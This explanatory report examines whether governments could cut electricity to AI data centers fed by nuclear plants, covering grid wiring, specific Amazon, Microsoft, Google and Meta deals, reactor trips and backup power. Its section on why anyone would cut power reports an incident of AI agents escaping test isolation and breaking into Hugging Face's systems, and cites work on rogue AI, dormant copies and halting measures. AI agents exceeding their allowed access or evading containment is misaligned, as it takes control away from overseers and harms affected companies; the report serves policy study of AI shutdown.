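# Nuclear plants co-located with data centers and regulators' power to stop them

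## What a co-located nuclear data center is, and what a power cut is meant to stop

A co-located nuclear data center takes its electricity directly from a nuclear power plant, through a line connected to the plant's own equipment before the point where the plant joins the public grid. Few such sites exist. Far more often, a technology company signs a contract to buy a nuclear plant's output but receives its electricity from the grid. Both arrangements are called "nuclear-powered", but the difference matters for whether a government could cut the site off in an emergency.

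Data centers' growing demand for electricity explains the interest in co-location. *How can nuclear energy support the rising energy demand from data centers?* (Stauff, 2026) cites a projection that they will go from 4 to 9 percent of US electricity use by 2030. A May 2026 law-firm alert on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives a range of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. A large campus can need hundreds of megawatts at all hours, and the wait for a new connection to the major US grids now often exceeds five years. A running reactor offers steady output, and a private line to it appears to let a data center avoid that wait.

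### From the reactor to the grid

Fission in the reactor core heats water, and steam spins a turbine that drives a generator. Transformers raise the generator's output to the few hundred thousand volts used on long-distance lines. The current then passes through a switchyard, a fenced area of breakers and heavy conductors where staff can connect or disconnect circuits. From there it reaches the point of interconnection, where the plant's equipment joins the transmission grid and meters measure the power the plant sells.

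A nuclear plant also draws power from the grid to run its safety equipment. It needs this offsite power even when the reactor is stopped, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends. Other power stations depend on the grid too, but a nuclear plant needs its connection for safety as well as for selling electricity.

A data center can connect on either side of the point of interconnection. If its line runs to the plant's switchyard, or to the conductors between the generator and the switchyard, it is a co-located load and takes power behind the meter. If its line runs to a substation on the grid's side, it takes power in front of the meter, even if that substation is across the road from the reactor.

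### Four supply arrangements

Stauff, who manages a nuclear applications group at Argonne National Laboratory, lists three ways to supply a data center with nuclear power: buying it through the grid, taking it directly from the plant behind the meter with a grid connection for backup and export, and taking it directly with no grid connection. This report splits the second option in two, making four, because a plant can export to the grid while the data center next door has no right, or no physical means, to draw power from the grid.

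Under a direct connection with no grid supply to the load, the data center gets no power from the grid, but the plant stays connected to receive offsite power and to sell whatever the data center does not use. Protective relays, which sense current flowing where it should not and open a breaker, usually safeguard this separation. When the reactor stops, the data center has only its own backup equipment. People in the industry dispute how complete the separation can be. In the case of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, the independent monitor of the regional power market argued that full isolation of such a load from the grid was an "illusion", as Mondaq reports. The argument has some physical basis, because the customer and the grid share a generator, so a disturbance on one side tends to reach the other.

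In a direct connection with grid backup, the plant carries the normal load and a second feed from the grid makes up any shortfall. In the law-firm alert's example, a 500-megawatt data center has 450 megawatts of dedicated generation and draws the other 50 from the grid. If the reactor is down, how much power the grid supplies depends on the service the data center has paid for, and some services let the grid operator interrupt supply in an emergency. To cut off this type of campus, someone has to disconnect both feeds.

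In a front-of-the-meter purchase, the data center draws its electricity from the shared grid rather than through a private wire from the nuclear plant. Its owner pays the plant under a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy the plant's output. If the reactor stops, the grid operator calls on other plants and the data center keeps running.

In full island operation, the plant and the data center have no connection to the wider grid, so no outside utility controls a breaker that feeds the site. Existing reactors are poorly suited to this arrangement because they rely on offsite power. Proposals for island operation mostly depend on small reactors that developers have not yet built. Stauff thinks these reactors could add capacity in the 2030s.

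### Who has a say

No single body controls the whole path from reactor to server. Seven have a part in it:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and can order them to stop.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, including the terms on which plants connect to the grid.
- The Department of Energy can issue emergency orders to power plants and grid companies, and it offers federal land for data center projects.
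- The grid operator balances supply and demand and can tell users to cut consumption; at Susquehanna this is PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C.
- The state utility commission oversees local utilities and retail sales of electricity.
- The plant owner runs the reactor and the equipment up to the point of interconnection.
- The data center owner controls the servers, and also the batteries and generators that stand behind them.

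The interconnection service agreement, a contract among the plant owner, the grid operator and the transmission line owner, sets the terms on which a plant connects to the grid. At Susquehanna, it also capped the co-located load. Congress and the states gave the public bodies their powers in order to keep reactors safe, prices fair and the power supply reliable, and did not have dangerous AI systems in mind.

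### Why anyone would cut the power

Governments and companies normally stop an AI system through software and user accounts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with stopping everything from escalators to AI agents, opens with two cases from the summer of 2026. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act through software tools) reached the open internet, although testers had meant to keep them isolated, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Neither stop required cutting the power, because in each case a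 company was able and willing to act.

Proposals for cutting power concern cases where the company cannot regain control of its AI system or refuses to stop it, or where the government no longer trusts the software controls. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give the examples of a data center running a rogue autonomous AI and an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large-scale cyberattack. If the system is only in data centers, they consider shutting it down "relatively technically straightforward". If it has spread to personal computers, they doubt that anyone could shut it down, and they list shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a subject for further research, along with electromagnetic weapons.

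The literature describes two kinds of power cut, one that disconnects a single data center campus and one that blacks out a region. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists power, data centers, networks, factories and robots as the five kinds of infrastructure a runaway AI would depend on. The framework has three classes of response and puts shutting down power as critical infrastructure in the most severe, in which authorities accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Disconnecting one campus is far less drastic and seems closer to the second class, which includes denying an AI its computing hardware.

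A private line appeals to planners because it serves only one customer, so disconnecting it would not black out a town. Shutting down the reactor instead would remove its whole output, including any power it was sending to other customers.

Power cuts could also help two rival states verify an agreement to halt AI development, since each would want proof that the other's chips were idle. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes powering off chips, or physically disconnecting them while foreign inspectors watch, as a last resort for states that do not trust subtler monitoring. This is expensive because the chips also stop earning money from permitted uses.

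This research is thin, and most of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that argues for the ability to halt AI development. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all wrote their papers there. The papers contain arguments about what a power cut would do, but no reports of a trial in which someone disconnected a working AI campus.

### Backup power and the length of a cut

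Builders of data centers plan for occasional losses of the main power supply. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes the usual backup, in which a source of instant power carries the load until generators, traditionally diesel, start and take over. If an order to cut power reaches only the power plant or the utility, the data center can therefore keep running until its generators run out of fuel.

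In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe an emergency chip shutdown that involves unplugging the data center from both its primary and backup power supplies. Inspectors could then confirm the shutdown from outside by measuring the site's power draw, if they know how much power it generates on-site, or possibly by thermal imaging. Measuring power draw is more complicated at a co-located site because the meter on a private line may belong to the plant owner rather than a utility.

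The same entry describes a narrower version, in which staff unplug only the AI chips and leave the rest of the building running. Scher and Thiergart prefer to keep other computing out of AI data centers, because cutting power to a whole building would also stop any important services that share it. They call this sharing "co-location", a different use of the term from a load connected to a power plant. Unplugging only the chips requires the cooperation of people inside the data center, and a government may be cutting the power because it lacks that cooperation.

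### What a cut leaves untouched

A successful power cut stops the chips on the site. This works much better against training a dangerous model than against using one that already exists. Training, the process that creates a model, can take 10,000 or 100,000 processors for a leading model, and few places have that many, so a cut may be enough to stop it for a while. Barnett notes that the trained model can then run on a cluster of only a few processors, and that the weights of the top open models, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, come to around one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also routinely produces many copies of the model, and nobody has found a way to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

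A power cut also doesn't undo what an AI agent has already done. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Perez lists power last and names the "utility or data center" as the party that typically controls it. Cutting power halts only what is running locally. Messages the agent has sent, payments it has made and records it has altered elsewhere stay as they are, and the sudden loss of power may corrupt the logs investigators would need to find out what happened.

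Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from neutralization, which removes the threat, and warns that lifting containment before neutralization is complete brings back the original problem. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other devices. On this view, the usefulness of a power cut depends on what people do before the power returns.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers why we can't just unplug an AI system. One obstacle it raises is that shutting down a system that helps run power grids, communications or finance could do civilization-wide damage. That worry applies more to a widely used commercial service than to a campus training an unreleased model, so an official deciding whether to cut power would need to know which of the two the data center was running.

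### The gap in AI law, and two questions

AI law does not say who may order a data center's power to be cut. Of the forty AI-governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none covers the power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a system down, but it does not cover electricity either. Perez proposes an emergency power over the infrastructure beneath AI systems, with stated reasons, a short expiry date and prompt review. The proposal lists computing providers, hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests as possible recipients of such orders, but not power plants. Any authority to cut the supply would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from energy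 and nuclear law.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the simple argument for an off switch assumes that people recognize the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. The last assumption needs particular care at a nuclear site. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can safely stop with a button, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. A nuclear plant seems closer to the chemical plant, because operators can end the chain reaction within seconds but must keep cooling the fuel afterwards.

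Two questions matter throughout this subject. Does anyone have both the physical means and the legal power to stop the electricity supply for this purpose? And would stopping the supply stop the computing? The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no. An order could shut down a reactor while the data center that buys its output through the grid keeps running. At an off-grid plant with a single customer, opening one switch might cut all power to the data center, but the switch's operator would have to agree to open it.

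## Which AI data centers are wired to a reactor and which only buy its output

Nobody can trace electricity on a shared grid from one plant to one customer, because every generator feeds the same network that every customer draws from. When a technology company buys a reactor's output through the grid, its servers use electricity from whatever plants are running. The purchase is a financial arrangement in which meters record how much the plant supplied and how much the company's buildings used, and the contract sets who owes what.

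Contractual supply is an agreement to buy a generator's output, while physical supply depends on the wires and breakers between the generator and a building. Physical supply is what matters to someone trying to cut off the building's power. Company announcements usually give detailed prices, years and megawatts but very little information about wires. The Susquehanna plant in northeastern Pennsylvania shows the difference best because Amazon has signed contracts there for both kinds of supply.

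### Susquehanna and Amazon

Susquehanna has two reactors with a combined output of roughly 2,500 megawatts (published figures range from 2,475 to 2,494). Talen Energy, which owns power plants and sells their output on the open market, runs the plant and owns 90 percent of it. Talen also developed Cumulus, a data center campus next door, and sold it in March 2024 to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Good (2024), reporting for S&P Global, gave the price as $650 million and the campus's potential size as 960 megawatts, a little under two fifths of what the plant can produce.

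The original contract was for physical supply. The campus had a direct connection to the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024), and Amazon committed to take power in steps of 120 megawatts over several years, starting in 2025. It had a one-time option to cap its commitment at 480 megawatts. Each step had a fixed price for ten years. Amazon also held two options to extend the deal by ten years, tied to the renewal of the reactors' licenses, which expire in 2042 and 2044.

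But the plant's interconnection service agreement allowed only 300 megawatts of co-located load. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 megawatts, and noted that Susquehanna had proposed modifications that would let it transfer the full 960. Two large utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected. That November the commissioners voted 2–1 against the increase because PJM had not shown that the plant needed the special terms in the amended agreement. The decision did not affect the existing 300 megawatts, and Talen said that Amazon could build the first phases of the campus within that limit.

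In June 2025 Talen and Amazon changed the arrangement. BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon* reports that Talen will supply up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, reaching that level no later than 2032. That maximum is double the original plan for the campus, more than six times what the direct connection could lawfully carry, and over three quarters of the plant's output. Talen could sell that much because the new contract doesn't use the direct connection. Susquehanna sends its power to the PJM grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail electricity supplier, and PPL Electric Utilities, the local utility, delivers the power. Talen can also supply other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania, which a private line to one campus could not do.

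### What feeds the Amazon campus in late 2026

The change needed physical work as well as a new contract. The companies scheduled the work for spring 2026, during a refueling outage, a planned shutdown to replace part of the reactor's fuel. Until then, Power Magazine reported, Talen would keep supplying the campus behind the meter under the 300-megawatt limit.

The outage went ahead. In Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, the company's president told investors that Unit 1 had reconnected to the grid the day before. Talen Energy's web page *Powering Data* describes the 2025 deal as supplying the campus "using the grid". Neither statement confirms that crews finished the rewiring. PPL's lines probably feed the campus by now, since the outage the companies had been waiting for is over. But this is an inference from a schedule, and transmission work often runs late.

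How much power the campus uses is also uncertain. According to an automated summary of Talen's May 2025 investor call on MarketBeat (2025), a stock-market site, the campus was heading toward 120 megawatts as several buildings came online. The summary carries a warning that it may contain errors, though the figure matches the first step in Amazon's original contract. A year later Talen was still reporting growing sales to Amazon, but these are a poor guide to the campus's own use because the new contract can cover other sites too. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is between 120 and 300 megawatts. The upper figure was the limit at least until the spring.

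What a shutdown order could achieve depends on whether the rewiring is complete, which is uncertain. If it is, the NRC could stop both Susquehanna reactors and the campus would still draw power from other plants. If the campus is still on the direct connection, its main supply does depend on Susquehanna, but either of the plant's two reactors can produce several times what the campus is likely to use, so stopping one would not necessarily cut off its power. An official who wanted to cut off the campus would do better to ask for its line to be disconnected, which would leave both reactors free to serve everyone else.

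The move to the grid also changes whom the official would ask to disconnect the campus. On the direct connection, the plant's owner controls the equipment that feeds the campus. On the grid, that equipment is controlled by PPL, a utility that routinely disconnects customers and has no reactor to manage. An official trying to cut off only this campus would probably find the grid connection easier to deal with.

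### Crane and Microsoft

The Crane Clean Energy Center, also in Pennsylvania, is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1. After Unit 2 suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, Unit 1 stayed shut until 1985. It then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it cost too much to operate. In September 2024 Constellation, which owns more nuclear plants than any other US company, agreed with Microsoft to reopen it. *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) describes the deal as a 20-year power purchase agreement meant to supply Microsoft's data centers. Constellation estimated that the restart would cost $1.6 billion, and in 2025 the Department of Energy lent it $1 billion towards that.

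The Crane reactor will send all of its 835 megawatts to the grid, and much of the work of the past two years has gone into reconnecting it. PJM agreed that the plant could reconnect in 2027 but found that the transmission upgrades needed to deliver all of its power safely might not be finished until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

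Constellation responded by seeking to move capacity interconnection rights to the Crane reactor from Eddystone, an older plant in the Philadelphia area that burns gas and oil. These rights let a generator in PJM count towards the region's reserve of dependable power and earn payments for being available. Two of Eddystone's units, of 380 megawatts each, were due to close in 2025, but the energy secretary has kept them open with a series of emergency orders. Constellation argued that the units could obey those orders without the rights. On June 1, 2026, FERC agreed to let it transfer 760 megawatts of the rights to Crane, and said this could help the reactor become fully operational before the end of 2030. Constellation would have had much less reason to seek the transfer if Crane were going to supply a campus next door by private line.

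The NRC has not finished approving the restart. In September 2026 it completed its environmental review and concluded that the restart would have no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). At that point Constellation still needed an exemption from NRC rules and three license amendments, which would let Crane run until April 19, 2034, when its old license was due to expire. The company says the project is ahead of schedule and the reactor will return in 2027. Acharya puts the return late in that year.

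Twenty years of deliveries to Microsoft starting in 2027 would last until 2047, thirteen years after the license Constellation is now seeking would expire. The company has said it will seek an extension to 2054, so the contract depends on a later NRC decision as well as the pending ones.

Microsoft's data centers would probably keep running if Crane stopped. The reactor has generated nothing since 2019, so every Microsoft data center running today runs without it. If Crane restarts in 2027 and the NRC then orders it to stop, PJM would call on other plants to make up the missing 835 megawatts, and the contract would determine who paid for the replacement power.

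The loss could matter more in a very hot or cold week, when PJM has little power to spare. In the worst case PJM might have to order cuts, but it would distribute them under its emergency rules, regardless of which customers had contracts with which reactors. A government therefore could not use a shutdown to single out Microsoft. It would have to cause a shortage across PJM's 13-state region, and the cuts might still miss Microsoft's data centers.

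### Two more reactors coming back

Two other closed reactors are preparing to restart, and coverage of them also often mentions AI. One is Duane Arnold, in Iowa. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* reports that its owner, NextEra Energy, expects it to supply 615 megawatts from 2029 in a partnership with Google. The power will go to the grid, and Google will pay for it. NextEra's chief executive has stressed that the contract keeps the costs off Iowa residential customers' bills. With the restart three years away, Google's data centers are in the same position as Microsoft's.

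Palisades, an 800-megawatt reactor on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan, is further along in its restart but has had more difficulty. Holtec International bought the plant after it closed in 2022. Some time after August 30, 2026, a fuel assembly (a bundle of rods that holds the uranium) tipped over as workers lowered new fuel into the reactor, and the restart stopped. The NRC approved Holtec's plan for retrieving the assembly, according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). The agency also told Holtec that employees in two departments were reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation, though it found no violations.

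UA.News' *US energy secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026* reports that workers have since recovered the assembly. Energy secretary Chris Wright expects the plant to be running by the end of 2026. Holtec has not set a date, but a source close to the company told The National that it hoped for March 2027. The later date seems more believable because workers had not finished loading the fuel when the accident happened.

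The National calls Palisades a "poster child" for a nuclear revival driven by AI data centers, but the label describes the market the plant is returning to more than any particular customer. Tom's Hardware links Crane to Microsoft and Duane Arnold to Google, but names no technology company for Palisades. Shutting the reactor again would remove 800 megawatts from the Michigan grid but have no obvious effect on any one AI developer.

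### Buying from plants that already run

Most of the nuclear power that AI companies have contracted for comes from reactors that never closed. Meta has been the most active buyer. In June 2025 it signed a 20-year deal with Constellation for the 1,121-megawatt Clinton plant in Illinois. In January 2026 it added 20-year agreements with another plant owner, Vistra, for more than 2,600 megawatts from Perry and Davis-Besse in Ohio and Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Power Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power* covers both, along with Meta's support for new reactors that two other companies plan to build in the 2030s.

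These contracts mainly finance the plants. Meta's money will keep Clinton open beyond 2027 and help Vistra pay for 433 megawatts of uprates, modifications that let an existing reactor produce more power. Meta gets predictable costs and a claim to carbon-free electricity, but its data centers still draw their power from the grid.

Amazon's second large nuclear deal follows the same pattern. In 2026 it agreed to buy 690 megawatts for 20 years from Constellation's Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. According to Asianet Newsable's *CEG Stock Rises Overnight*, 190 of those megawatts will come from an increase in the plant's capacity due between 2030 and 2032. The contract supports Amazon's operations across the PJM region, and Fox 5 DC's *Amazon, Constellation back expansion of Maryland's only nuclear plant* reports that all of the plant's electricity "will continue to flow directly to the PJM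 grid". No single data center depends on Calvert Cliffs, so a shutdown there would not cut off power to any of them.

In October 2026 Google agreed to buy power from a group of reactors. It will support 890 megawatts of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to Krishnan (2026), *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*. A separate 15-year agreement covers 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing PJM fleet. The companies have not said exactly which reactors they will upgrade. A Constellation spokesman named six sites, but those sites have 12 reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*. An official who wanted to stop Google's supply would therefore have no specific reactor to act against.

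Some buyers are even harder to identify. Constellation's chief executive discussed several new long-term contracts with investors in mid-2026 but named only one customer, Walmart, which will buy 176 megawatts from the Dresden plant, mainly for a distribution center in Illinois. The American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* says the contracts begin between 2029 and 2032. Outsiders therefore can't match every reactor to its customers from the public record, which would matter a great deal if shutting down a reactor also shut down its customers.

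The federal government also has money in several of these plants. Besides the Crane loan, the Department of Energy has lent to Holtec for Palisades and conditionally offered Vistra up to $4.2 billion for its uprates. Constellation (2026) lists a conditional commitment of up to $5 billion for its own uprates among its third-quarter results. A long shutdown at Crane or Palisades would put federal loans at risk, so the Department of Energy has a reason to argue against one. Disconnecting a data center wouldn't create that risk, though the risk wouldn't stop a government determined to shut down a plant.

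### Is any direct connection still planned?

Among these deals, only the original Amazon contract at Susquehanna involved a private line from an operating reactor, and the companies have agreed to stop using it. Talen still advertises its experience with both "behind-the-meter" and grid-connected supply, and the 300 megawatts that FERC left in place show that a plant can have permission for a private connection. But when an analyst asked on the May 2026 call whether unfinished federal rules on co-location were holding customers back, Talen's chief financial officer said customers were keen to connect to the grid and take power as soon as possible.

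Large customers originally wanted private lines to get power sooner. If they can now get it sooner through the grid, or get far more of it, as Amazon did, they have less reason to fight for a direct connection at an existing plant. Most of the plans that still depend on a direct connection involve unbuilt reactors.

The table shows where the main deals stand in late 2026. Its last column assumes that an order stops only the reactor.

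| Plant | Buyer | Megawatts | Wiring | Status | Would stopping the reactor darken the data center? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania, original contract | Amazon | 960 planned, 300 allowed | Direct connection, behind the meter | Replaced by the 2025 contract; rewiring due in spring 2026, completion unconfirmed | Possibly, if both reactors stopped, and only until backup generators took over |
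| Susquehanna, 2025 contract | Amazon | Up to 1,920 by 2032 | Through the grid, delivered by PPL | Runs to 2042; deliveries growing | No |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 835 | Through the grid | Restart due in 2027; exemption and license amendments pending in late September 2026 | No |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google | 615 | Through the grid | Restart due in 2029 | No |
| Palisades, Michigan | No technology company named | 800 | Through the grid | Restart delayed; estimates run from the end of 2026 to March 2027 | No |
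| Clinton, Illinois | Meta | 1,121 | Through the grid | Operating; 20-year contract signed in 2025 | No |
| Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley, Ohio and Pennsylvania | Meta | Over 2,600, including 433 from uprates | Through the grid | Operating; 20-year contracts signed in 2026 | No |
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Amazon | 690, including 190 from an uprate | Through the grid | Operating; uprate due 2030–2032 | No |
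| Constellation reactors in PJM | Google | 890 from uprates, plus 2,700 from the existing fleet | Through the grid | Operating; first uprate due in 2028 | No |

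## What happens on site when the reactor, the direct line or the grid connection is cut

A data center connected directly to a nuclear plant can lose power through a cut at the reactor, on the private line, or where the plant joins the grid. Equipment faults occasionally cause all three, so engineers already know most of what happens next. They have studied these cuts mainly to keep the plant safe and the data center running, and much of the equipment they installed for that purpose would counteract a cut ordered by an official.

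### When the reactor trips

In a reactor trip, control rods enter the core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In some designs the rods fall by gravity, while at a boiling-water plant such as Susquehanna, hydraulic pressure drives them up from below. Either way, the chain reaction ends within a few seconds. Operators can trip the reactor from the control room, and automatic systems do it when a measurement such as pressure or water level leaves its permitted range.

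When the reactor shuts down, steam production falls, valves stop the flow to the turbine, and relays disconnect the generator, usually within a minute. The unit then supplies no power to the grid or the data center.

After a shutdown, the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments left by fission continue to decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's earlier thermal power and falls to roughly 1.5 percent after an hour and 0.5 percent after a day. Each Susquehanna reactor makes close to 4,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so its fuel still gives off around 20 megawatts a day after a trip. Pumps must carry this heat away, and they normally run on offsite power. An official who ordered a shutdown and also cut the plant's grid lines would remove the preferred power source for cooling just as the plant came to depend on it.

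A tripped reactor may return within hours or stay down for weeks. *Nuclear Power for Data Centers Playbook* (Epiney, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from Idaho National Laboratory, estimates from NRC data that a pressurized-water reactor, the most common US type, has about 1.1 unplanned stops a year. Most follow routine disturbances, after which the reactor stays off for an average of 138 hours, nearly six days. Unplanned stops of all kinds reduce output by about a week's worth a year. The data include past decades, and today's plants probably trip less often.

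A data center can switch to its grid feed if it has one, and otherwise must rely on its own equipment. If a second reactor is still running, the operator may be able to supply the data center from it. Contracts can rule out some of these options. For example, the terms for Susquehanna that FERC accepted in 2023 require the load to separate when the plant's own generation stops.

### How long batteries and generators last

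The instant source in a data center's backup system is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that typically lasts several minutes at a large cloud data center. Epiney and colleagues give these general figures:

| Backup source | Time to take over | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| UPS batteries | Under 1 second | Minutes to hours |
| Large battery storage | Under 1 second | 1 to 4 hours |
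| Diesel generators | 5 to 10 seconds | Hours to days |
| Natural gas generators | Minutes | Months to years, if the gas supply holds |

Batteries can't power a campus through a six-day reactor outage, and diesel generators can do so only with fuel deliveries. A large diesel generator burns about 70 gallons an hour for each megawatt it supplies, so a 300-megawatt campus would need about 21,000 gallons an hour, or around 60 tanker loads a day. Gas generators supplied by pipeline could keep the campus running for as long as the outage lasted, so a government that stopped only the reactor would achieve very little.

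Not every site has full backup. Data centers typically install enough generators to carry normal operations, according to *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a co-location guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. Owners avoid running the generators for long periods because this raises the risk of failure, and running emergency generators outside an emergency can violate air-pollution permits. The owner of a campus that only trains models might do without generators, since a training run can restart from its last saved state. If its power were cut, that campus would stop as soon as its batteries ran down.

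### When the direct line opens

If a breaker on the private line opens, the data center switches to its batteries and generators, as it would after a reactor trip. The reactor is still running, but it has lost the data center's load.

A load rejection is the sudden loss of a large part of a generator's demand. Steam still pushes the turbine as hard as before, but the electrical load holding it back has shrunk, so the turbine speeds up. Valves close within a fraction of a second to reduce the steam flow to the turbine. The reactor's heat is still producing steam, however, and most plants can send part of it past the turbine straight to the condenser, which turns it back into water. If this bypass can take enough steam while the control rods bring the power down, the reactor keeps running at a lower level. Otherwise, pressure rises and the reactor trips.

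When the data center stops drawing power, the effect on the plant depends mostly on the grid. If the generator is still connected, the power that was going to the data center flows to other users instead. The grid is large enough to hold the turbine at almost constant speed, and operators may not need to change the reactor's power as long as the transmission lines have room for the extra output. The disturbance is more serious if the lines are already full or the data center was taking most of the generator's output.

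How much load a reactor can lose without tripping depends on its design. EPRI cites training material from Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, in which a pressurized-water reactor trips if it loses more than half its load. Many boiling-water reactors can bypass only about a quarter of their full steam flow, so they generally tolerate smaller losses. EPRI's requirements for newer designs call for a reactor that can lose its entire load without tripping, and the AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the newest in the country, follow that approach.

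EPRI warns that the grid may not cushion the loss of a behind-the-meter load, so the plant could trip more easily than if the same data center took its power through the grid. The warning applies most to a large load behind a single generator. It applies less to a plant like Susquehanna, where the permitted load was a small share of its output and the rest already went to the grid.

Each load loss or trip heats, cools and strains the equipment, even when the plant handles it well, so designers assume a certain number of them over a plant's life. Opening the private line once should cause few problems, and of the three cuts it is the most likely to leave the reactor running. Opening it repeatedly, in a series of tests for example, would use up some of that allowance.

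### When the grid connection opens

When a plant's grid connection is cut, it loses its offsite power and most of its customers. A generator that was producing 1,260 megawatts may suddenly have only a data center of a few hundred megawatts to supply. At most existing US plants, the turbine valves then close and the reactor trips, so the data center loses its nuclear supply too.

Emergency diesel generators then start, usually within about ten seconds, and power the pumps and instruments that keep the fuel safe. They couldn't keep the data center running. EPRI describes them as specialized machines that serve only safety systems and have a small percentage of the plant's total capacity.

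The NRC expects that reactors will sometimes lose power from the grid, and its general design criteria require power supplies both on and off the site, with two independent circuits from the grid. A separate rule covers station blackout, in which offsite power and the emergency generators both fail. Each plant must show that it could keep the core cool for a set number of hours in a blackout. Epiney and colleagues estimate that each reactor loses offsite power about once every 42 years, for 18 hours on average. Though rare, this is one of the events safety analysts take most seriously, because it leaves cooling dependent on fewer machines.

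The plant's technical specifications, a binding part of its operating license, also limit how long the reactor can run after losing an offsite circuit. Under the NRC's standard version, an operator who loses one of the two circuits has 72 hours to restore it. An operator who loses both must restore one within 24 hours or begin shutting down. Some plants have permission to take longer. Even if a reactor kept running after losing the grid, it would normally have to stop within a day or two, regardless of the data center's demand for power.

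Running a campus on a reactor without the grid also poses practical problems. On a large grid, thousands of generators together match supply to demand. A reactor feeding one campus would have to do this alone, and an AI training campus's demand can jump or collapse as jobs start and stop. Most US reactors run at steady power and change it slowly. If the campus disconnected itself, the reactor would have no load left and would probably trip. EPRI considers restarting without the grid, known as a black start, undesirable even for plants that could do it.

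Engineers can design around some of these problems. France's reactors, for example, can drop to "house load", in which a unit that has lost the grid keeps running only to supply its own equipment. That protects the plant but falls far short of supplying a campus for weeks.

### The three cuts at Susquehanna

Susquehanna illustrates how much the size of the load matters. According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), the plant has two 1,260-megawatt units, and the 2023 agreement allowed up to 150 megawatts of load behind each. The example below compares that 300-megawatt total with the 480 megawatts PJM requested and the 960 originally planned. It assumes the direct wiring that Talen and Amazon later agreed to replace, with the load split evenly between the units.

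| Campus load (MW) | One unit trips: load that loses its source (MW) | One unit trips: output to spare if the other unit carries the whole campus (MW) | Both units trip: load needing another source (MW) | Grid lost: share of plant output the campus could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 960 | 300 | 12% |
| 480 | 240 | 780 | 480 | 19% |
| 960 | 480 | 300 | 960 | 38% |

If one unit trips, the other could carry the campus at any of the three sizes. In their 2024 protest, American Electric Power and Exelon argued that the load would probably still have to draw on the PJM grid during an outage at the plant. According to Good, Talen answered that the second reactor would provide redundancy.

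Even if the second unit has enough capacity to supply the whole campus, it may not be allowed to. PJM's proposed amendment banned equipment that would switch the load to the other unit automatically, and required PJM's authorization before any switch. FERC rejected the amendment, so the ban never took effect, but the effect on exports shows why PJM wanted it. With a 300-megawatt campus, the plant exports 2,220 megawatts when both units are running. If one unit trips and its 150 megawatts of load disconnects, exports fall to 1,110 megawatts. If the surviving unit picks up the whole campus, they fall to 960. With a 960-megawatt campus, the difference between the two outcomes grows from 150 to 480 megawatts, which PJM would have to find elsewhere within minutes of losing a reactor.

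**Both units trip.** Neither unit can cover for the other, so the campus needs 300, 480 or 960 megawatts from somewhere else. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Susquehanna and PPL told FERC the project's design would isolate the data center so that it couldn't unexpectedly draw on the grid during an outage. If that isolation works, the campus has only its own backup power. At 960 megawatts, diesel generators would burn about 67,000 gallons of fuel an hour.

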